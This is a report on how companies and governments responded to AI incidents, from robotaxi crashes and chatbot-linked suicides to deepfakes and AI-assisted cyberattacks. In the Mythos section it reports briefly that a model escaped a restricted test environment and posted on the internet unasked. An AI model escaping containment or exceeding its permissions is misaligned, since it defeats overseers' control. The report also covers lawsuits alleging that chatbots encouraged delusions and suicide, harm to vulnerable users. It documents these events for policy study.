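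In June 2021 NHTSA issued a binding order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, with serious crashes reported within a day. This is another level 3 response, but it came 39 months after the Tempe crash. By then there had been a string of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and a new administration had taken office, so Herzberg's death was at most one of many events that led to the order.

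### Cruise, October 2023

The next big test was a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days later, a level 3 response. The DMV needed no new law, because Cruise could not operate without drivers unless it held those permits. The injury was only part of the reason for the suspension. The DMV called the cars unsafe, but it also accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety, saying that the company had at first left out the footage of the dragging. In August, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a robotaxi collided with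 a fire engine.

Arizona had acted even faster in 2018, without an elaborate permit system. In both states, an official could stop one company without legislation and without stopping the rest of the industry. Federal regulators had granted no permission that they could withdraw, but in 2024 NHTSA used its 2021 reporting order to fine Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

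### Marcus's prediction

In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of large language models, predicted in *WIRED* that 2023 would see the first chatbot-related death, perhaps by suicide. The prediction was unusually easy to check. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he later called it one of his darkest and noted that it had come true within months.

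In March 2023 the Belgian press reported that a man had taken his own life after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. According to Wikipedia, which relies on what his widow told journalists, he had become extremely anxious about climate change and the chatbot encouraged his delusions. Marcus had named an event and a year, and both matched, so his prediction counts as correct. But "chatbot-related" requires only that people publicly connect a death to a chatbot, and nobody has shown that the man would otherwise have lived.

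Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on the model's safety (level 2). A Belgian minister called it a serious precedent (level 1). The case doesn't seem to have led to any law, but it raised two questions that came up again later. Marcus asked that spring whether children should have access to these bots without an adult present. The technology-policy scholar Matt Perault told Document Journal (2023) that a judge would probably not protect the chatbot's maker under Section 230, the US law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. If Perault was right, grieving families could sue AI companies in ways they could seldom sue social networks.

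### From one lawsuit to a statute

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users converse with invented characters. The connection was not public at the time, so almost nobody outside his family could have responded. This report therefore measures the delay before a response from October 22, 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused his death. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same day.

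The case produced the only substantive ruling that Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) found in a survey of chatbot-harm cases up to October 2026. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, so Section 230, the subject of Perault's forecast, did not decide the matter. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She did not decide whether the allegations were true, but other families now knew that such a case could survive the first attempt to have it dismissed.

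Legislators had begun to act before the ruling. That same month, New York enacted a budget law that requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. In California, Senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it.

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. A week later, the company announced parental controls. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The inquiry is level 1 because it only required the companies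 to answer questions. Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee the following week.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, seven weeks after the Raine suit and almost a year after Garcia's. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. It also lets people harmed by violations sue. It is a level 4 response.

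Garcia's suit is much more likely than the Raine case to have led to SB 243. Padilla introduced the bill before Adam Raine died, and the state Senate passed it before his parents sued. The Raine case may have helped the bill through its last stages, but so may Reuters's revelation that summer that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Despite all this publicity, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

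### Settlements and state lawsuits in 2026

The parties in Garcia's case told the court in January 2026, before any trial, that they had agreed to settle. The case formally ended on October 15, and the docket does not include the settlement's terms. According to Moen, three other suits by families against Character.AI also settled, and at least one of the four settlements was part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. As of October 25, 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

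Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In November 2025 it had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a large level 2 change for a company so popular with teenagers. The bankruptcy can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to serious revenue problems.

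State governments have since become the most powerful plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them its products were safe when they were not. These suits count as level 3 because they are attempts to enforce existing law, although no judge had ruled on any of them by late October.

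Besides suicides, the complaints allege dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, misuse of children's data and encouragement of delusions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion. The deaths are the gravest allegations, but the attorneys general took their method from a successful campaign against social media companies. Many of the claims resemble those that states had made against Meta, which settled in August.

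### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, according to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026).

The account's suspension became public later that month. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would refer dangerous users to the police more readily, and in April it apologised for not having alerted them. Both the promise and the change of practice are level 2. How much changed is difficult to judge from outside. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six major US AI companies and found that no company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to contact the police, so nobody outside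 OpenAI can check whether its new criteria would have led it to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Companies do refer some users. In September 2026 police arrested a woman in Florida after Anthropic reported messages in which she said she would attack a sheriff's office.

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June, four months after the shooting. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). The best-known part of the bill is a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which platforms could avoid by getting a safety plan approved. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations.

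Attention returned in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia, which had hired lawyers in July to explore a case against OpenAI, then asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but it was not clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

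As of December 5, C-34 was still in committee, so nearly ten months after the shooting the government's own response remained at level 1. The bill is likely to pass because the Liberals have a majority. If it does, Tumbler Ridge will be only part of the reason. Canada had been trying to legislate on online harms for years, and an earlier bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge to the committee alongside suicide and self-harm. It also links the bill to Amanda Todd, a teenager who died in 2012 after online abuse. The shooting may explain why a bill about social media covers chatbots so prominently.

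### One death or many?

Each delay in the table starts on the day the public could first connect the event to AI. For the Setzer and Raine cases, that is the day the parents sued.

| Case | First company response | Highest level reached so far | Evidence that the case caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg, 2018 | 1 day | 3: Arizona suspends Uber, 8 days | Strong |
| Cruise, 2023 | Within weeks | 3: California suspends permits, 22 days | Strong, though Cruise's conduct afterwards also counted |
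| Belgian death, 2023 | Days | 2: Chai works on its model | Strong |
| Setzer, 2024 | Same day | 4: New York, about 6 months; California, almost 12 | Good for California, weaker for New York |
| Raine, 2025 | 1 week | 4: California, 7 weeks | Weak, as the bill was already far advanced |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Within weeks | 2: OpenAI changes its police referrals | Strong |

One event involving a self-driving car was enough to prompt an official to use existing powers. Statutes on chatbots took longer, and at first glance they seem to have required repeated deaths, as the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite would suggest.

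The dates only partly support that. When Padilla introduced SB 243, the public record contained only the Belgian case, Garcia's suit and a Texas suit that two parents had filed against Character.AI in December 2024. The Belgian death had been public for almost two years without producing a bill in California, whereas SB 243 came three months after Garcia's suit. The circumstances of Garcia's case probably explain the difference better than the additional death does. Her son was an American child, she had sued a named company, and she was willing to speak to legislators. The Belgian case involved an adult in another country whose widow stayed anonymous, which gave California's politicians a much weaker argument for a bill. There are too few cases to separate these factors, and chatbots had also become far more popular in the meantime.

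The accumulation of cases mattered more for what followed than any single case. Nine states probably wouldn't have sued OpenAI over one family's loss. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had joined in a dozen complaints against the company before it helped file four more on October 14, 2026, and each complaint adds allegations, documents and people who can testify.

Lawsuits have had to do this because official incident reporting doesn't. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and compared the criteria with current law. California's SB 53 assesses incidents separately, so each suicide falls far below its 50-casualty threshold. The researchers cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency. No single conversation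 among them would trigger a report. In the test, psychological harm reached the level of concern only when the researchers grouped related cases, which SB 53 does not provide for.

So the public learns of a pattern of deaths mainly when families sue, and most of what the families learn in court can be lost to the public when they settle. A settlement may be the best outcome for a bereaved parent, but Garcia's ended the case before the evidence was tested at trial. It also left open whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a question every state with a chatbot law will eventually have to face.

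## Faked voices and images

In June 2018 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported a bet among researchers about deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has made or altered to show people doing or saying things they never did. The researchers bet on whether, by the end of that year, anyone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that passed two million views before somebody debunked it. The "yes" camp would win Manhattans and the "no" camp tiki drinks, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, a repost by climateerinvest (2018).

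The "no" camp seems to have won. Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, wrote in Undark in December 2018 that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections. The deadline was still eighteen days away, but no such video turned up before it passed.

For a bet over drinks, this was a well-made prediction because it specified an event, a number and a date. Its main weakness is that a fake good enough never to be exposed would not have counted. It also didn't cover how governments would respond to such a video.

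### The elections that deepfakes were supposed to disrupt

Other forecasters expected more. The Next Web (2018) quoted Hany Farid, an expert on detecting doctored images, who thought deepfakes would start to appear in the 2018 midterms and the 2020 presidential election. At a congressional hearing in June 2019, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, warned that it would be too late to act once viral deepfakes had polluted the 2020 election. The law professor Danielle Citron told the same hearing that a deepfake could tip an election. Hwang, however, bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in 2020.

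Hwang was right again. Most of the misleading videos that spread in 2020 were made with ordinary editing tools, including one altered to make Joe Biden seem to greet Floridians as Minnesotans. Two campaigns did show deepfakes to American voters, but they did so to warn people about the technology, and both said the footage was fake.

Paul Barrett of New York University, who had put deepfakes first on a list of disinformation threats for 2020, suggested that the warnings had deterred would-be fakers by convincing them they would be caught. An article in the AI Incident Database gives a simpler reason, that the technology was not yet realistic or easy enough to use. The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* had argued in 2019 that propagandists didn't need deepfakes. For example, a false story that the pope had endorsed Donald Trump spread widely in 2016 without any real evidence,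 because people wanted to believe it.

Experiments support the Verge's explanation. In autumn 2020, researchers tested deepfakes on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the videos made people think worse of the politician they targeted, but only about as much as other fake news and traditional attack ads did.

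The 2024 election was a better test, because convincing fakes had become cheap to make by then. If poor tools had been the only obstacle in 2020, fakes should have mattered more in 2024, and many people expected them to. Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November*, reported two political consultants' fears and noted that just 44,000 votes in three swing states had decided the previous election.

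Afterwards, an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute examined 78 deepfakes from elections held in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the misleading content in the other half cheaply without AI. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting people to see it, and that AI does not make that cheaper. They therefore had a prediction to defend, and their sample could not include deepfakes that nobody caught. Tech Brew (2024) also reported a warning that it took until about 2018 to piece together what had happened in the 2016 election, and that nobody may ever produce a comparable account of 2024.

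The closest thing to the feared event happened in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

Some US states acted before any incident had occurred. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election if it was intended to sway the result, and California passed a civil law covering the last 60 days. Both laws are level 4 responses. About twenty states had rules on election deepfakes by the 2024 vote. Anyone who predicts that a stolen election would lead to new laws has to account for those that states had already passed because they feared one.

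### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "malarkey" and told them to save their votes for November. *Forfeiture Order* (2024), issued by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. An acquaintance cloned the voice for $150, and a calling company placed 9,581 calls in one evening. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a Democrat who was organising a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

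Eighteen days later the FCC published a unanimous ruling that robocalls using AI-generated voices are illegal unless the recipient has agreed to receive them or an exemption applies. This is a level 3 response, and a very fast one for a federal agency. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), shows why the FCC could act so quickly. Congress had restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in 1991 without defining either term, so the commissioners only had to confirm that a cloned voice is artificial. They had opened an inquiry in November 2023 and had already indicated how they leaned. Twenty-six state attorneys general had written to support that reading on January 16, five days before the calls, and no one who commented opposed it.

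The ruling was therefore already in progress when Kramer's calls went out. The calls may have sped it up, and one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, cited them in his statement. But the FCC could act quickly because it already had the power to do so, much as Arizona did when it suspended Uber's testing within days.

The ruling played no part in Kramer's punishment. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse him or Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls onto the network, of breaking the robocall law. In September 2024 it fined him $6 million under a 2009 law against faking caller ID, which would also have applied if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and follow a compliance plan, which Telecompetitor (2024) says included checking who its customers were.

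New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organising the calls, but argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reported that Kramer did not intend to pay the FCC's fine.

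Kramer testified at trial that he had been worried about the lack of regulation and wanted to send a wake-up call about AI, which would make his robocalls a deliberate warning shot. He faced decades in prison, so he had an obvious motive for saying this, and the jury could acquit him without believing it. The robocalls hastened a ruling on robocalls but did not lead to national rules for AI in political campaigns.

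Two federal agencies considered such rules that year, but neither adopted one. In July 2024 the FCC proposed making political advertisers on television and radio disclose their use of AI. Schneier, a security expert, noted that the agency had no authority over streaming, social media or web advertisements, and that the proposal immediately set off a partisan fight. The FCC had taken eighteen days to apply an old law to cloned voices, but it never finished this new rule. The Federal Election Commission, which had asked for public comments on a deepfake rule in August 2023, decided in September 2024 not to write one.

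### The 2026 midterms

Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that federal law still did not regulate AI in political advertising when the 2026 campaign began. Only state laws applied specifically to the practice, and the campaign strained them far more than any earlier campaign had.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the project's count had reached 220 by mid-October, with at least $137 million spent on them. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That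 implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 promoting such advertisements in 2024, when deepfakes had been expected to decide the election.

Disclosure of AI use was poor. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican opponent of New York Governor Kathy Hochul. In it, Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani seem to walk through a park, having a conversation that makes both look bad. The video named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor in small text but did not mention AI, which a New York law requires political communications to disclose. In August, the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's use of AI.

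More than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one count had no AI disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Many states don't require disclosure, so these videos weren't necessarily illegal. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the patchwork of state laws for the gaps in disclosure. The rules failed to ensure that voters learned they were watching AI footage.

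The campaign also confirmed part of a forecast from August 2023, when political experts at the University of Virginia warned in *Is That Real?* (McKenzie, 2023) that political operatives could make deepfake attack ads and release them at the last minute to turn an election. They were right about who would make the fakes. Schiff and many others had worried more about foreign governments and anonymous trolls, but Blakeman's campaign put its name on the screen. Nobody has shown that an AI ad turned an election, though. Representative Thomas Massie lost a Republican primary in which an AI video attacked him, but The Fulcrum concluded that President Trump's endorsement of his opponent and tens of millions of dollars in outside spending probably mattered more, and that the video's effect was unknowable.

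### Schoolgirls, Taylor Swift and the Take It Down Act

Nobody needed to forecast sexual deepfakes, because the technology began with them. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 was putting the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. In April 2018 a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread across the subcontinent, apparently because her investigations had offended the ruling party, according to Knowable Magazine. The company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The Verge wrote that year that the real damage was "in pornography, not politics", and criticized most coverage for treating it as a side issue.

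Two sets of events in the United States changed that. In October 2023, students at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude images of girls in their classes. Two of the victims, 14-year-olds Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, began campaigning with their mothers for new laws. In January 2024, the same week as the Biden robocall, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post got more than 45 million views before X removed it, and the company temporarily blocked searches for her name.

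Senators from both parties responded to the Swift images within a week by introducing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it that July, but the House never voted on it.

The schoolgirls had more influence on the bill that became law, the Take It Down Act. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and Mani and Berry helped them launch it. Cruz often said that Snapchat had left the images of Berry online for almost nine months, until his office contacted the company. The Senate passed the bill that December, but the House did not pass it before the session ended. It was reintroduced in 2025 with Melania Trump's support. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, with Massie voting against it, and it became law on May 19.

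The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act is a level 4 response and came 19 months after the school cases and 16 months after the Swift images. The 48-hour rule directly addresses Berry's complaint, which makes the link to her case unusually clear. Swift's case must have helped by making the problem widely known, but it is hard to say how much. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal rule, arguing that people could abuse it to get lawful material taken down.

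### Grok

Around the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the site, would edit photographs on request to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

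The new Act was of limited use because it punishes people who publish such images but does not regulate the tools that make them. Congress had also given platforms a year to set up their removal systems, so X did not have to meet the Act's 48-hour deadline until May 19, 2026.

Other governments used powers they already had. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Both blocks were level 3 responses, but both countries restored access within weeks, after X promised new safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on January 12, and the European Commission opened one under its own platform law on January 26. California's attorney general wrote to xAI on January 16 demanding that it stop producing and distributing the images.

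Britain also had a law ready, passed in 2025, that made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. They announced in the second week of January that they would, and it took effect on February 6. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act for a second time on January 13. As Kingdon's model predicts, the scandal advanced measures that already existed.

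xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics called turning abuse into a premium service. On January 14 it said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Both changes are level 2. The second came after the first national blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation, so pressure from governments probably contributed to it.

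### Why Congress acted on one kind of fake

Politicians and journalists spent years fearing that deepfakes would be used to steal an election, but the federal law on deepfakes was a response to sexual abuse, mostly of people outside politics. Before Kramer made his calls, a bipartisan group of senators had proposed banning deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates. Congress did not pass that bill, so the lack of a proposal does not explain the difference.

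Free speech is a large part of the explanation. American courts protect political speech, including parody, more strongly than almost anything else. In July 2024 Musk shared a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Governor Newsom of California promised in response to sign a bill against such material, and he signed several that September. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of them, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with Section 230, which limits internet companies' liability. Intimate images of private people raise free-speech questions too, but most states already had laws against sharing real ones without consent, and legislators could extend the same principle to fakes.

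Politicians also have different interests in the two cases, since no candidate gains from nude images of schoolgirls but many now use AI in their advertisements. Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms, which gave the party that controlled Congress a reason not to restrict them. Mani and Berry could also describe exactly what had happened to them and name the companies that had failed to help, whereas a voter misled by a deepfake may never find out.

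Sexual deepfakes have harmed thousands of identifiable people, but nobody has yet shown that a deepfake decided an American election. The forecast that such an event would force Congress to act has therefore not been tested or disproved.

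## AI-run cyberattacks and the Mythos model

A deepfake that decides an American election is still hypothetical, but AI has already done most of the work in several cyberattacks. In the first to become public, a spying campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude for 80–90% of the operation, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Governments did very little in response. Five months later, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding serious software flaws, and within ten weeks the US government had issued an executive order and forced the company's best models offline.

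### Forecasts of attacks and forecasts of action

Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign on November 13, 2025, and predicted that sophisticated attacks would keep getting easier. It said less experienced groups with fewer resources might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. In December, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that sophisticated attackers were already preparing to exploit the next model. In April 2026, Anthropic forecast that the ability to find serious software flaws would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use it safely.

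These forecasts give dates for the attacks but don't predict how governments would respond. The "Three Mile Island for AI" forecast does predict a government response, but it has no date and doesn't specify whether a cyberattack would count. Some people expected the November disclosure to bring action. Matthew Mittelsteadt, who writes about AI policy, recalls in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) that the disclosure made front pages and briefly seemed like it might make the world take the threat seriously.

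### The Claude espionage campaign

The spies tried to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude made mistakes, such as presenting public information as a stolen secret.

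This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model is powerful and its investigators are good. The day after publication, the company corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to say that it had made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic had banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and improved its detection systems. These steps were a level 2 response.

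The government responded with a hearing. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, shows that three Republican chairmen cited Anthropic's report when they invited the companies to appear, so the disclosure almost certainly prompted the invitation. Two subcommittees held the hearing on December 17, 34 days after the disclosure. Its official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that the morning session covered quantum computing and cloud security as well as the espionage case.

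LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody at the session put forward a concrete legislative proposal. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired it, said "we're screwed" if Congress got this wrong, and suggested setting up a bipartisan working group. Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat, attacked President Trump in his opening statement for letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. He also asked Congress to renew an expiring law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. As Birkland would expect, the politicians used the event to argue for policies they already supported.

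Graham wanted the government to be able to test new models quickly for abilities that matter to national security, AI companies to have a way to share threat intelligence, and defenders to have stronger AI tools. Mittelsteadt describes the hearing as the biggest response Washington could manage and writes that the case was nearly forgotten by the new year. The hearing was a level 1 response, although all three of Graham's ideas resurfaced the following June.

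### Mexico and JadePuffer

In the month of the hearing, someone began breaking into Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude and an OpenAI model. By mid-February 2026 the campaign had reached nine agencies. Claims Journal (2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that discovered it. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files and documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. The taxpayer figure is far larger than Mexico's population, so it presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Live Science also lists 15.5 million vehicle registrations, and Mittelsteadt mentions records of domestic violence victims.

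According to Mittelsteadt, AI did about 75% of the work. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, while TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* attributes it to one person. Gambit didn't believe a foreign government was involved. If that is right, Anthropic's forecast about attackers with fewer resources came true within weeks.

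Some of the supposed victims disputed the story. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. Gambit also had a reason to make the case sound dramatic, because it announced that it had raised $61 million when it published its findings. But Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts involved, which supports Gambit's central claim that someone had tried to use their models to hack. Gambit said the hacker had turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, but OpenAI said its tools had refused to help.

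The bans were again level 2. Claims Journal reported little reaction from the Mexican government beyond denials and a remark from the national digital agency that cybersecurity was a priority. Officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it isn't clear that these were the same breaches. Researchers said publicly that the campaign should "serve as a wake-up call". Mittelsteadt considers the campaign the largest warning shot up to that point and found that it drew little or no policy reaction.

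In late June 2026, an attacker that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer used an AI agent in a ransomware attack. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. According to CyberScoop, Sysdig considered this the first case of an AI agent managing an extortion operation from the break-in to the ransom note, although the agent did not carry out every step.

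Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, gives a more sceptical view from Expel, another security company. An Expel researcher noted that a person was still directing the AI, and not very skilfully. The attacker had kept no keys for unlocking the files and provided no bitcoin address for the ransom. Such an attack is useless as extortion, but the victim still loses the files.

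Five weeks after Sysdig's report, Mittelsteadt wrote that only a handful of specialist outlets had covered the news, and described no government response. That puts JadePuffer at level 0, though this rating relies on one essay. JadePuffer also had little time to attract attention, because Hugging Face disclosed its own intrusion about two weeks after Sysdig's report.

### Mythos and the banks

On April 7, 2026, after the Mexican thefts and before JadePuffer, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

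Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organisations, so they could repair important software before others had equally capable models.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). None of Anthropic's published examples was specific to banks, though one browser flaw could have exposed data from a victim's bank. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

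Connor Leahy of Control AI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had also expressed grave concern. CyberScoop reported that Graham led another briefing in the House, this time behind closed doors, and that Ogles planned a hearing about Mythos.

These responses were still level 1, but they were much faster and involved more senior people than the response to the espionage case. In April, officials were alarmed by the damage that people could do with Mythos and paid far less attention to what it had done on its own. During testing, Mythos had escaped from a restricted environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without anyone asking it to. Mittelsteadt points out that Anthropic disclosed this deep in a 244-page document, and that it drew little reaction. The episode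 resembles the Hugging Face intrusion more closely than anything the bank regulators were discussing.

### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

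The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
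4. The government and the developer together choose partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than its release to the public. News reports often describe this simply as a 30-day review before release. The order also says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

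Other parts required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, in voluntary cooperation with the AI industry, and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. People like JadePuffer's operator were therefore already a priority for US prosecutors, at least nominally, before the attack.

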